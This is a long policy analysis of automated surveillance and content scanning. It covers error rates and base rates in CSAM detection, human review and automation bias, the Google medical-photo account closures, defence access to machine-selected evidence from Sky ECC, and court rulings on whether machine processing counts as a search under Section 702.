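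Conversely, a report can be criminally relevant and still concern somebody who meant no harm. The Bundesregierung's *Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder* (2025), the German government's answer to a parliamentary question, gives the examples of a person whose phone automatically downloaded an abuse image from a group chat and a parent who finds such an image on a child's phone and forwards it to the school as a warning. Since a change in the law in 2024, prosecutors can again drop such cases. So the 106,353 relevant reports should not be read as a count of offenders, or the other 99,375 as a count of software errors.

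The German figure matters even though it cannot show how accurate the software is, because the police received tens of thousands of reports in a year about things that German law does not punish. Vogtschmidt objected in particular that such reports intrude on the intimate privacy of minors. A legislator weighing that intrusion can reasonably count all 99,375 reports, but one judging the software would need to know why the BKA set them aside. The BKA could find out by sorting a random sample of 400 by reason, which would estimate each reason's share to within about five percentage points.

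It is just as unclear what happens to the relevant reports. In September 2026, members of the AfD party asked the government how many of the 106,353 had led to investigations, searches, charges or convictions (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues, 2026, *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum*). Other countries' figures do not answer the question either. Denmark received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases, but one case can cover several reports about the same user, as Sweden pointed out to the Commission. Even the totals differ between sources, with NCMEC counting 79,174 reports concerning Poland in 2024 and Poland counting 9,293 from all its sources.

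### What the scientists and their critics dispute

In 2023 a large group of academics signed an open letter asking the EU to abandon its plan for compulsory scanning. They wrote that scanning the messages of a single app in the EU would produce "millions of errors every day". In *Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies*, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection asked what that estimate was based on, since the academics had also complained that nobody had evaluated the tools openly.

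If 50 million people each send 20 messages a day, the app carries a billion messages a day, and a text classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.2 per cent would wrongly flag about two million of them. That estimate is plausible for some tools, though few text and emotion classifiers with published results have a false-positive rate nearly that low. It is far too high for hash matching. If hash matching wrongly matched one image in 100 million, it would make ten errors a day even if every message contained an image.

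The Canadian centre also objected that the academics demanded an "acceptable" number of errors without specifying one, and that they seemed to mean zero. This criticism is fair, and a legislature could answer it by setting a limit. It could decide, for example, that a scanning system may wrongly flag no more than one user in 100 each year. For people who send 50 messages a day, that would require a false-positive rate of about 5 in 10 million. Vendors could then aim for that rate, and auditors could test whether they had met it.

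The centre's comparison with speed cameras is weaker, because drivers often speed. If one driver in 20 is speeding and a camera has the error rates of the detector in the first table, 98 per cent of its flags are right. If the same camera were used to detect something that one driver in a million does, almost all its flags would be wrong.

The centre's practical argument is that companies have used PhotoDNA for years and the "false positive apocalypse has never materialized". Google's ten errors in 1,834 flags support this argument, but they don't help in judging a classifier that looks for new images or grooming. The academics wrote that, in practice, user complaints rather than AI lead to the discovery of new abuse. The centre replied that Google's classifier processes millions of images a year and that companies presumably use it because it works. But the number of images processed only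 shows how widely companies use the tool, and would be the same if nearly every flag were wrong.

The academics also warned that attackers could create innocent pictures that match an entry on the list, to frame someone or flood the police. The centre compared this to setting off a false fire alarm, which the law punishes, and added that making such a picture is much harder without access to the list. Both points are reasonable, but a deliberate attack would still make the formula unreliable, because it assumes that f reflects accidental matches, and an attacker can send as many false matches as he has time to make.

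By November 2025, EU governments had dropped compulsory scanning from their draft. Eighteen researchers welcomed the change in a new open letter, heise online's *Cybersecurity Experts* reports, but objected that companies could still choose to scan text and video and to look for new abuse images. They argued that AI is far too imprecise for this, and that some errors are unavoidable because a message's meaning depends on its context. Their examples were harmless exchanges between relatives, close friends or teenagers. Their case is stronger than the earlier letter's because it concentrates on the tools with the highest false-positive rates.

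The Commission answers such worries by citing layered checks and adjustable thresholds, two safeguards that companies reported. Layered checks can be very effective. Suppose a second detector, also with a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, examines the million or so messages flagged in the first example. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, it keeps 810 of the 900 guilty messages and only about 1,000 of the innocent ones, which raises precision from 0.09 per cent to 45 per cent.

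In practice, the mistakes of two detectors tend to overlap, particularly if both learned from similar examples. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's mistakes, about 500,000 innocent messages remain and precision is only 0.16 per cent. An auditor should therefore ask for the second detector's error rate on messages that the first one wrongly flagged, not its error rate on ordinary messages, which will look much better. People can do the second check, but then someone reads the innocent messages, which is part of the harm critics want to avoid.

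If the threshold is adjustable, the recall lost by raising it depends on how well the software separates guilty messages from innocent ones. For a rough idea, suppose the scores of guilty and innocent messages follow bell curves of the same width, spaced so that a threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent has a recall of 90 per cent. The table shows the results for the billion messages as the company raises the threshold.

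| False-positive rate | Recall | Guilty messages flagged | Innocent messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 54% | 543 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 35% | 351 | 1,000 | 26% |
| 1 in 10 million | 20% | 204 | 100 | 67% |

Real scores seldom follow such neat curves, so the exact numbers matter less than their direction. A company can reduce false flags to a number reviewers can handle, but in this example it then finds only a fifth to a third of what it is looking for. Supporters of scanning sometimes quote the precision of a strict threshold and the recall of a lenient one, so an overseer should insist on both figures for the same threshold.

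The Commission concluded that people "overwhelmingly" confirm what the software flags. Only Google and Yubo reported how often their reviewers confirmed flags, so the conclusion rests on 1,834 hash matches at Google and on Yubo's cases, 13 per cent of which went unconfirmed. The conclusion is probably right for known images, where Google's evidence is good, but the only evidence for new images and text comes from Yubo, a small app.

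### Monitoring a named suspect

The academics wrote in 2023 that errors would become acceptable only if authorities targeted scanning at cases where there was already suspicion. Targeting helps so much because the evidence behind a tap raises the base rate in the formula before the software examines any calls.

In the average American wiretap of 2015, 1,454 of the 6,422 communications were incriminating, a base rate of 23 per cent instead of one in a million. The detector from the first example would flag 1,309 of the incriminating communications and about five of the innocent ones, so its precision would be 99.6 per cent. A much cruder detector that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of innocent communications would still have a precision of 84 per cent on the wiretap, but it would wrongly flag 50 million of the billion messages.

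These figures are probably too favourable, because a suspect's innocent calls can closely resemble the guilty ones. A drug dealer uses the same nicknames and slang when he arranges a game of football, and may well be talking to the same people. If the software wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the innocent calls, precision would drop to 57 per cent. A false-positive rate measured on the general public is therefore no substitute for one measured on calls from earlier taps.

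The base rate also depends on what the police are looking for. If they search the same 6,422 communications for a single threat to kill, the base rate is about 0.016 per cent. The detector would probably find the threat, but it would also flag about six innocent communications, so precision would be around 12 per cent. Seven flags are easy to check by hand. The danger is treating each one as 99.6 per cent reliable, like the drug flags, because they came from the same software and the same suspect.

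When the base rate is high, missing incriminating calls becomes a larger problem than flagging innocent ones. At a recall of 90 per cent, the software would miss about 145 incriminating communications in the average tap and wrongly flag five innocent ones. It could also miss a call that clears the suspect, because it isn't set to look for one. A defence lawyer therefore has good reason to ask for a search of the unflagged calls too.

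Targeted monitoring has this advantage only if the suspicion is well founded. Suppose an agency targets everyone who sent one of the million flagged messages in the first example. Only about one in 1,100 of those people sent a guilty message, so the monitoring starts from a base rate of 0.09 per cent, roughly 250 times lower than in the average wiretap. A judge can check for this problem by asking what share of the communications intercepted in the agency's earlier taps, approved on similar grounds, was incriminating.

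## Reviewing flagged communications by hand

Services and agencies often answer worries about errors by promising that a person checks what the software flags. The reviewer is supposed to catch the software's mistakes before they hurt anyone and to supply context the software lacks, such as the fact that a family was waiting for a doctor to call. The law relies on this check too, and the EU's highest court has required a non-automated re-examination before authorities act on some kinds of automatic match. A reviewer can do the job if she sees the original communication, understands its language, is free to reject the flag and has enough time, which is usually the first of these to run short.

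### How many reviewers it takes

The detector that scanned a billion messages, 1,000 of them guilty, raised about a million flags. If a service gets that many every day and a reviewer spends one minute on each, the work takes about 16,700 hours a day, which requires about 2,080 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. Covering weekends with people who work five days a week raises that to about 2,900, before allowing for breaks and holidays. Each reviewer would open 480 messages a shift and find a guilty one every two or three days. A reviewer who has just read a thousand innocent messages can easily miss a guilty one.

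Most organisations wouldn't pay for that, so they shorten the queue. The table compares three ways to do this. The threshold figures come from the bell-curve example in the previous section, and the last row assumes that a second model ranks 80 per cent of the guilty messages in its top 10,000.

| Choice | Flags read a day | Reviewers | Guilty messages read | Guilty messages nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
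| Read every flag | 1,000,000 | 2,080 | 900 | 100 |
| Raise the threshold | 10,500 | 22 | 543 | 457 |
| Read a random 1 per cent | 10,000 | 21 | 9 | 991 |
| Let a second model sort the queue | 10,000 | 21 | 720 | 280 |

Raising the threshold makes the system look better, because reviewers confirm 5 per cent of flags instead of 0.09 per cent. But it also more than quadruples the number of missed messages, which statistics about flags don't include.

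A random sample gives a fair estimate of precision but does nothing for the people behind the other 990,000 flags. The service could truthfully say that people review its flags whether it acts on the unreviewed ones or drops them. But acting on them punishes innocent people without any review, and dropping them loses almost everything the service was looking for.

Sorting with a second model works best here, but only if the 80 per cent figure is right, and reviewers can check that only by also reading a sample from the bottom of the queue. The second model should not see the first one's verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim from an earlier screening step can change a model's judgement even when the model can inspect the evidence itself.

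### Automation bias

People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine. In a trial that ran from June to August 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, this group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the doctors with unaltered advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT.

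The average understates the effect of the planted errors. If they did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the drop was about 23 points in each. But the comparison group had good advice, so part of the gap may come from the help those doctors received. The trial can't separate that help from the harm of the errors because no group worked alone.

A larger experiment used a task closer to checking flags. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI", though the researchers had written all the answers, including the wrong ones. People spent about 55 seconds on each table and judged roughly two thirds of the answers correctly. They caught 82 per cent of misspelt figures and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong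 row or column. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. A reviewer deciding whether a message legally amounts to a threat faces that harder kind of check.

Some participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer answers, both wrong and correct, so they let more errors through but were no less accurate overall. A monitoring agency that lets reviewers confirm a flag with one click, but asks for a written reason to dismiss it, should expect more confirmations. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI did better than those who viewed it favourably, mainly because they overlooked fewer errors.

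Other research points the opposite way. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public. Participants first made an identification themselves and then received a machine's recommendation. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The rate of automation bias, meaning following wrong advice, was 9.0 per cent in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other. This suggests that reviewers can also dismiss correct flags. But the participants had their own earlier answers to defend, whereas a reviewer working through a queue usually sees the machine's verdict first. The study's measure of automation bias also left out problems that people missed because the machine did not flag them.

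Reviewers' expertise seems to matter as well. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, and many of the studies that found it used paid online workers, who had no stake in the answer and had reason to hurry. A detective reading messages in her own case may therefore be less prone to the bias than a contractor with 480 items to clear by the end of a shift. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of the bias appear to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

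Better interfaces may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's general accuracy score and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the judgement of three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, though the true gain could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9. An agency could copy this by showing reviewers where independent models disagree. The method would fail on mistakes that all the models share, since a green light on a wrong flag could make a reviewer less careful.

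### Hearing what the transcript says

A reviewer who listens to the original call can still mishear it if she has read the transcript first. The best-known example is a call that David Bain, a young New Zealander, made in 1994 to report that he had found his family murdered. A court convicted him of killing them. While police were digitising the recording for his retrial in 2009, an officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing. Phonetics experts for both sides agreed that the officer had misheard. The court had the passage cut from the recording, and the jury found Bain not guilty.

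Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, played a 15-second extract to 50 students. At first, nobody heard the phrase "I shot the prick", and 19 students heard no words at all. The researchers then told half the group that some people heard that phrase, and about half of those students thought the speaker might have said it, nearly all with some confidence. The researchers first suggested a different phrase, "I can't breathe", to the other students, and 84 per cent accepted it. When the researchers then suggested "I shot the prick", about half accepted that too. A listener's confidence is therefore poor evidence of hearing correctly, although courts rely on lawyers and judges to check disputed transcripts by ear.

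The experiment was small and used a passage that may contain no words, so the effect should be weaker on a clear call, but it does not disappear. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, made their reference transcripts by correcting the software's version of clear recordings. Though trained in phonetics, they missed several of its errors in the early rounds. Of the software's word substitutions, 26.5 per cent made sense, sounded like the recording and changed the meaning. In one transcript, "I did look at that" had become "I didn't look at that". In a separate pilot study, fewer than half of the reviewers corrected wrong place names and pronouns.

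The software also supplied words for 57 of 69 passages that the linguists could not make out, and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap. A reviewer reading the transcript could not tell that anything was inaudible. For calls that could lead to an arrest, she should listen and write down what she hears before opening the transcript.

Transcription errors can also count against the speaker. Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026), in *Lost in Transcription*, showed talks with accurate or faulty subtitles to 207 Americans, and the faulty subtitles lowered their ratings of both the speaker and the talk. The effect was no larger for any one accent, but it would happen more often to people whose accents confuse the software. Nobody has shown that the same happens to suspects, though a reviewer reading a garbled call could easily think the caller was being evasive.

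Reviewers who see only a summary or a score have even less to go on. A reviewer who reads the cocaine seller's original message will see that he was joking, but one who sees only a summary without the joke will probably confirm the flag. A reviewer who has only a threat score of 0.91 can do little except trust it or guess. Probation staff in England and Wales use a tool called Justice Transcribe to transcribe and summarise meetings, and Harrington and colleagues note that the check on its output may cover only the summary. The Ministry of Justice regularly publishes the number of meetings summarised and an estimate of the time saved, but no measure of accuracy.

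### The father and the medical photographs

Seeing the original is sometimes not enough either. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen, and he took photographs to track the problem. A nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video appointment. The father's Android phone had automatically copied the pictures to his Google account. The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022), which calls him only Mark, reports what followed.

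Google's classifier for new abuse images flagged the photographs, and under the company's procedure a human moderator would then have confirmed that they met the legal definition. Two days after the father took them, Google disabled his account for "harmful content". He lost his emails, his contacts and the photographs of his son's first years. Because his phone contract was also with Google, he lost his number and could no longer receive security codes for other services. He appealed and explained the infection, but Google refused a few days later without giving a reason.

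Google also searched the rest of his account and reported him to NCMEC. The San Francisco police served search warrants on Google and his internet provider within a week of the photographs, asking for his searches, location history, messages and every file he had stored. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred" but could not tell him, because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter that December. He appealed again with the police report, and Google refused again.

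The reporter who saw the photographs thought the decision to flag them was understandable, since they were explicit pictures of a child's genitals. Google said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness, and that its search of the account had found another troubling video, of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark, the account holder, could no longer open the video but thought it showed his wife and son one morning. The digital rights group EFF objects that, because a few pictures were wrongly flagged, employees went through his whole collection of family and friends' photographs.

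Google also disabled the account of a father in Houston who had taken similar photographs at a paediatrician's request. The police cleared him after he showed them his messages to the doctor. Neither he nor Mark recovered his account, though one of them got back some of the data that Google had given to the police, according to the technology blog Pixel Envy.

Like the software, the moderator was probably checking whether the picture showed a child's genitals in a way the rules forbid. The context that mattered was in the messages about the appointment, not in the picture. The police had the authority to look for that context, and they cleared both men once they had it. Google still stands by its decisions, so anyone calculating figures from its reviewers' judgements would count these flags as correct.

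### How appeals have changed

In October 2022 Jasper (2022), in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, promised on Google's behalf that users would get fuller reasons and could submit documents from doctors, other professionals or the police. That would have answered Mark's complaint fairly directly. In 2023 Google locked Jennifer Watkins, an Australian medical worker, out of her account after one of her seven-year-old sons uploaded a video of his bottom for a dare. According to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald, the company told her the reason was child exploitation, but it refused her repeated appeals for more than a month and restored the account only a day after a reporter asked about it. A mother in Colorado had also got her account back only after the newspaper intervened.

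Since June 2023, Google has limited how many appeals it will review for some violations, according to its log of policy changes. The limit for child abuse cases is two, and a Google reviewer looks at any new information in the second appeal. Google also lists milder penalties, such as a warning or the loss of certain services. People whose accounts it closes for child exploitation may be unable to download their data, according to Google's *Your account is disabled*.

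An appeal adds little if it only repeats the original review. TSPA's *User Appeals* notes that using the same process again makes decisions more consistent but also makes an appeal more likely to repeat a mistake that process caused. One American woman lost her accounts on Meta's platforms after linking her teenage son's profile, which she said held only cycling and ski racing videos. ABC7 News' *More Facebook, Instagram accounts falsely linked to predatory behavior restored* reports that she appealed and was permanently banned within 20 to 30 minutes.

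People in the EU can take some disputes with platforms to outside bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe. More than 14,000 users asked it to review a ban or restriction, and it accepted over 5,000 disputes. By the end of March 2026 it had received enough evidence to fully assess fewer than 150 suspensions, according to Courthouse News. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) reports that in most suspension cases platforms are unable or unwilling to hand over the content. These disputes cover every kind of suspension. Cases like Mark's would be even harder to review, because the law restricts who may see the pictures.

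### Signs that review is only nominal

An inspector can often tell from the agency's own logs whether reviewers are approving the machine's flags without properly checking them. She should compare the share of flags they confirm with the precision that the base rate makes plausible. For hash matching, a confirmation rate of 99.5 per cent is believable. For the million flags in the first example, careful reviewers would reject more than 99.9 per cent, and a team that confirmed even a tenth would accuse about 100,000 innocent people a day if each flag concerned a different sender.

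The manager of a review team can test whether reviewers accept the machine's errors by adding known innocent items to the queue with the machine's flag attached. If reviewers confirm 60 out of 200, they are accepting 30% of the false flags. The manager should also check each reviewer's results, since the team's average can hide one person who confirms every flag.

The next thing to check is the time spent on each item. Someone who closed a four-minute call after nine seconds did not listen to it. A longer time is less informative, because in the emissions experiment people spent as long on the AI's wrong answers as on its right ones, and their time had almost no correlation with their accuracy.

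The third sign is that nobody reads items the software did not flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people who use automated systems in aviation and similar work overlook problems the system fails to report. Reviewers who see only flagged items cannot notice such problems, however carefully they work.

### When software chose the evidence

In a criminal trial, defence lawyers have the greatest need to see the unflagged messages. The hacking of Sky ECC, an encrypted phone network like EncroChat, gave police about 1 billion messages from 70,000 phones, according to *The future of data driven investigations* (Oerlemans and Royer, 2023). At ten seconds a message, one person would need roughly 1,500 years of full-time work to read them. The messages therefore have to be selected with software, and each choice of search word or threshold helps determine which ones the prosecutor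 sees.

Suppose police charge the man who sold "tickets", and their software has picked out 400 of his 20,000 messages. If he really did sell concert tickets, the proof may lie among the other 19,600, in a complaint about a seat or a request for a refund. His lawyer therefore needs all 20,000 in a form she can search. She also needs the words, questions, model version and threshold that produced the 400, and error tests on similar messages to show how often the software misses the kind of material that would help her client. Giving every defendant a billion messages would expose the private lives of thousands of other people, but a court could hand over the client's own conversations in full and allow a supervised search of the rest.

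Defence lawyers say they get far less. Justus Reisinger, writing for the legal charity Fair Trials, says they receive spreadsheets of chat messages without the raw data or a record of who has handled it. *Legal Aspects of the EncroChat Operation* (Oerlemans and Van Toor, 2022) cites a debate among lawyers in the Netherlands about access to such data sets and about Hansken, a search system for digital evidence.

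A Spanish court acquitted defendants who had not received the original Sky ECC data. According to an account quoted in Computer Weekly, the court noted that the files had no digital signature or hash value to prove that nobody had altered them. It also held that the defence must have access to the original data when digital evidence is the only evidence of guilt.

In October 2026 Austria's constitutional court ruled that Austrian courts may use foreign chat logs only if doing so respects Austrian fundamental rights. A disproportionate intrusion on privacy can therefore make the logs inadmissible, according to APA-OTS's *Verfassungsgerichtshof* (2026), a press release from a lawyer in the litigation. Austria's supreme court must now apply that test to messages from Sky ECC, EncroChat and ANOM, a similar network.

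The EU's Court of Justice is considering who may challenge the French hack. Crimesite's *Advocaat-generaal EU-hof* (2026) reports that the court's advocate general, whose opinions do not bind the judges, has concluded that people prosecuted in other countries must in principle be able to contest in a French court how police obtained the Sky ECC messages. These cases concern the legality of the hack and the integrity of the files. A defendant could win on both points and still not learn which search produced the messages used against him, or what that search left out.

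## Deciding when machine processing counts as a search

Software that picks out 400 of a defendant's 20,000 messages has to process all 20,000. On a hacked phone network, it also processes the messages of thousands of people whom the police never accuse and whose messages no officer reads. American and European courts have differed on whether this processing itself intrudes on privacy. If it does, an agency needs a legal justification before running the software. Otherwise, the legal limits begin only when someone looks at a result or acts on it.

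### The case that only people invade privacy

In December 2005, days after newspapers revealed that the NSA was monitoring some Americans' international calls without warrants, the federal appeals judge Richard Posner defended computer sifting in the *Washington Post*. He argued that a computer cannot invade anyone's privacy by sorting data, because it is not sentient. In his view, the sorting protects people's privacy by keeping most private messages from reaching an intelligence officer.

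Most legal scholars still think a computer cannot intrude by itself, according to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*. Matthew Tokson argued in 2011 that the harm lies in exposure to another person, "an observer capable of judging us and imposing social sanctions". Everyday experience supports this, since few people feel that anyone has read their mail when a spam filter checks it.

The Supreme Court held in 2005 that a drug dog's sniff of a car at a traffic stop is not a search, because it reveals only the presence of drugs, which nobody has a right to possess. The same reasoning would apply to software that reacted only to incriminating messages. But the detector that scanned a billion messages wrongly flagged about a million of them, and if reviewers open those, each reading is an intrusion even on Posner's view. The argument therefore gets weaker as the number of false flags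 grows.

American judges also disagree about how much of someone's privacy is already lost when a machine finds a match. In United States v. Wilson (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to known abuse images. No Google employee had looked at those files, and an officer opened them without a warrant. The appeals court for the western states held that this was an unlawful search, because the officer learned more by looking than the match had revealed. In a similar case in 2018, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi decided that opening the files only confirmed what the software had found.

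### The case that software can

Software can harm people without anyone reading a message. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which oversees Section 702, gave the example of an algorithm that adds an American to a no-fly list. The traveller cannot board a flight, whether or not an officer ever saw the email that led to the listing.

Software can also store conclusions about people. Posner was writing about computers that looked for names, addresses and phone numbers, but a language model can record that a woman is pregnant, short of money or angry with the government. Even if no person has seen that record yet, anyone with access could find it with one question. Many of the harms in Daniel Solove's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006) involve making private information easier to reach in this way.

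People may change their behaviour if they know that software scores everything they write. Someone may leave out a joke because it might raise their score, without knowing whether a person would ever read it.

Posner's argument works well for a filter that keeps nothing about the messages it lets through, but badly for a system that stores a score or summary for each sender, as recent monitoring tools can.

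### How Section 702 works

Under Section 702, the NSA chooses foreign targets abroad, and American companies must hand over the targets' communications. Once a year, the surveillance court reviews certifications, which set out the kinds of intelligence the agencies may collect, and the agencies' rules for choosing targets and for minimising and querying what they collect. The court does not approve the individual targets, of whom there were almost 350,000 in 2025.

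When an American writes to a target, that message is collected too. The agencies call this incidental collection, and the NSA has refused to estimate how often it happens. The NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center can search the material. Before running a query, an analyst normally needs a foreign-intelligence purpose, search terms that are not too broad and a recorded reason based on facts. These rules don't apply to an operation that isn't a query, so how much they protect people depends on how a query is defined.

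### The rulings of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 the NSA asked the court to approve rules that separated "processing" data from querying it. The rules defined processing as turning raw data into intelligible form, or "any machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize" it. *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications*, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives labelling and indexing as examples. The definition excluded software actions that presented information for a person to inspect, or that made "affirmative use" of information for investigation, analysis or prevention without anyone inspecting it.

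The court accepted the rules in April 2023. It reasoned that the law defines a query by retrieval, so preparing data for retrieval is not a query. In the court's view, privacy is at stake when a person or an algorithm inspects or uses information, and prepared data sits unused until then. The court also weighed processing under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and found the intrusion small compared with the government's interest in foreign intelligence. It approved a classified NSA system that automatically builds smaller datasets from the main collection, because analysts still had to run an ordinary query to see the contents.

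Section 702 contains no exception for processing, so this definition allows some analysis outside the limits that Congress wrote. The court's position on indexing is sound, since no search tool works without an index. The words "identify" and "label" are more troubling because they could cover software that marks the caller as disloyal as well as software that marks a call as being in Arabic.

A year later the court considered a CIA tool that, according to ODNI (2024), processes Section 702 information more efficiently without a query. The court explained that it would "help CIA personnel review large volumes of information efficiently" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2024-A and Its Predecessor Certifications*). The tool mines data as it arrives. When analysts run a query, they can choose to include the tool's results, which are then limited to material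 related to their search terms.

The CIA's rules had no exception for processing, and the agency did not add one. The court still approved the tool on 4 April 2024, applying its reasoning from the NSA case. It had thus adopted an idea from one agency's rules as its interpretation of the law itself. The government redacted the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tool uses a language model or what "mining" produces.

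### Drawing the line at what people can observe

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, the Texas Law Review note on these rulings, proposes a general test of whether a system makes protected information observable to others. Under this test, information that stays inside the system is harmless, whatever the software does with it. Anything that reveals it, such as showing it to an analyst or putting a name on a no-fly list, deserves legal scrutiny, though it may still be approved.

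The note also concludes that software cannot lawfully run these queries by itself, because the rules require a reason before anyone opens the database, and a model would have to open it to find one. Orin Kerr, whose work on digital searches the note draws on, left AI out of his analysis because its workings are so hard to explain. But the note argues that a court need only examine the system's inputs and outputs.

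The test gets harder to apply when software produces conclusions before anyone asks for them. Suppose a model scans an agency's whole collection every night and ranks everyone in it by how likely they are to help smugglers.

If the system sends the top 20 names to an analyst each morning, the test works. The software has shown information to a person without anyone recording a reason beforehand, so the list would be an improper query under the court's reasoning.

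If the ranking stays in the database until an analyst asks who might help smugglers, she is running a query and must record a reason, such as an informant's report of smuggling through a certain port. That reason supports her query, but it is not evidence against any of the 20 people on her screen. The model had already ranked everyone in the collection before she recorded it.

The test is weakest when the ranking affects an ordinary search. Suppose the analyst looks up a foreign suspect's phone number, gets 3,000 messages and has time to read 50. If the software uses its nightly scores to order the results, the scores determine whose messages she reads, but the log will show a routine search for a phone number. The order of the results is arguably observable, but the published accounts of the rulings do not address this.

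The note's test therefore controls what leaves the system but does not limit the judgements its software makes about people. A court could close part of the gap by treating a recorded conclusion about an identifiable person as a use of information, as it would an entry on a no-fly list. The agency would then have to justify what a model is meant to determine before running it. Such a rule would need exceptions, because the NSA has to label people as American or foreign to protect Americans.

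Patel, of the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns to reform surveillance law, criticises the same rules in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Just Security). The extra rules for searching for an American apply when an analyst types something that identifies one, such as a name or email address. A language model matches on meaning, so an analyst could ask who is organising a protest and get the name of someone who never used the word "protest". The model could also write and refine its own search terms. Patel concludes that a model can get around the limits on access to particular Americans' messages by processing everyone's.

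Patel is right that rules about the names analysts type do not protect Americans against searches by description. The note is right that the ban on fully automatic queries is a real safeguard. But while the ban requires a person to make each query, it does not require her to have grounds to suspect the people in the results.

### Filtering tools and a secret ruling

The distinction between organising and searching has already caused problems. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), Justice Department officials learned in August 2024 that the FBI had a "filtering" tool that let staff search Section 702 data for Americans without following the rules. The FBI did not count these searches, record reasons for them or get the required approvals. The department told the court that it had switched the tool off in early 2025. Because a filter narrows what an analyst already has,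 she could easily think of it as sorting, even when she is using it to find one American's messages.

The court returned to the subject in a ruling of 17 March 2026, which is still classified. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports that the court found problems with how agencies used "filtering tools" to query the data. The Brennan Center, citing newspaper reports, adds that the FBI had been using a second, similar tool and that the NSA and CIA had comparable ones.

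In April 2026, the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish the ruling within 15 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*. The government still had not published it on 29 October, when Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused it of breaking the law by withholding the ruling. The government is appealing, according to a senator's speech in the Congressional Record. Legislators are therefore debating the law while the public cannot read the ruling that deals most directly with this boundary.

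### Searches for Americans and the warrant dispute

The leading case concerns Agron Hasbajrami, a US resident whom the FBI arrested in 2011 as he tried to travel to Pakistan to join a terrorist group. The government had collected some of his messages because he was writing to a foreign target. FBI staff found them by querying the Section 702 database with his identifiers, then used the messages to get orders to tap his communications and search his property.

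In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York held that the collection was lawful but that each query for an American's messages should be tested separately under the Fourth Amendment. It worried that a huge store of messages, available on request, made "a query more like a general warrant", the kind of unlimited search order the amendment was written to prevent. It sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether such queries need a warrant.

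The trial judge, LeShann DeArcy Hall, decided in an opinion released in January 2025 that the government needed a warrant to query the messages it had collected. American law allows an exception to the warrant requirement for foreign intelligence, partly because getting a warrant can take too long. DeArcy Hall accepted the exception for collecting the messages but not for querying them, because the government had not shown that the queries were urgent.

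In *EDNY Opinion in Hasbajrami Undermines FISA 702*, Croner (2025), a former NSA lawyer, criticizes the decision, arguing that collecting and querying are parts of one process, since the government uses queries to find the messages it lawfully holds. On this view, it makes no sense to require a warrant for querying but not for collecting. Croner also points out that every query must already be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence.

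The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has taken the same position for years. In its March *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), it again declined to test each search for information about an American separately, and judged such searches "in the context of the [Section 702] program as a whole". But the court had ruled against the government a month earlier, when it found the rules for a new drug-trafficking certification unreasonable because that collection was likely to bring in far more irrelevant information about Americans.

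Croner's practical objection to requiring warrants is the workload. The four agencies ran 69,207 queries for Americans in 2023, while the court's 11 part-time judges issued 352 individual surveillance orders. Requiring a warrant for every query would have meant almost 200 times as many orders. Later figures weaken the objection. In December 2024 the government reported 2,275 FBI queries for Americans over about three months, a rate of roughly 9,100 a year, though it left out queries made with the filtering tool.

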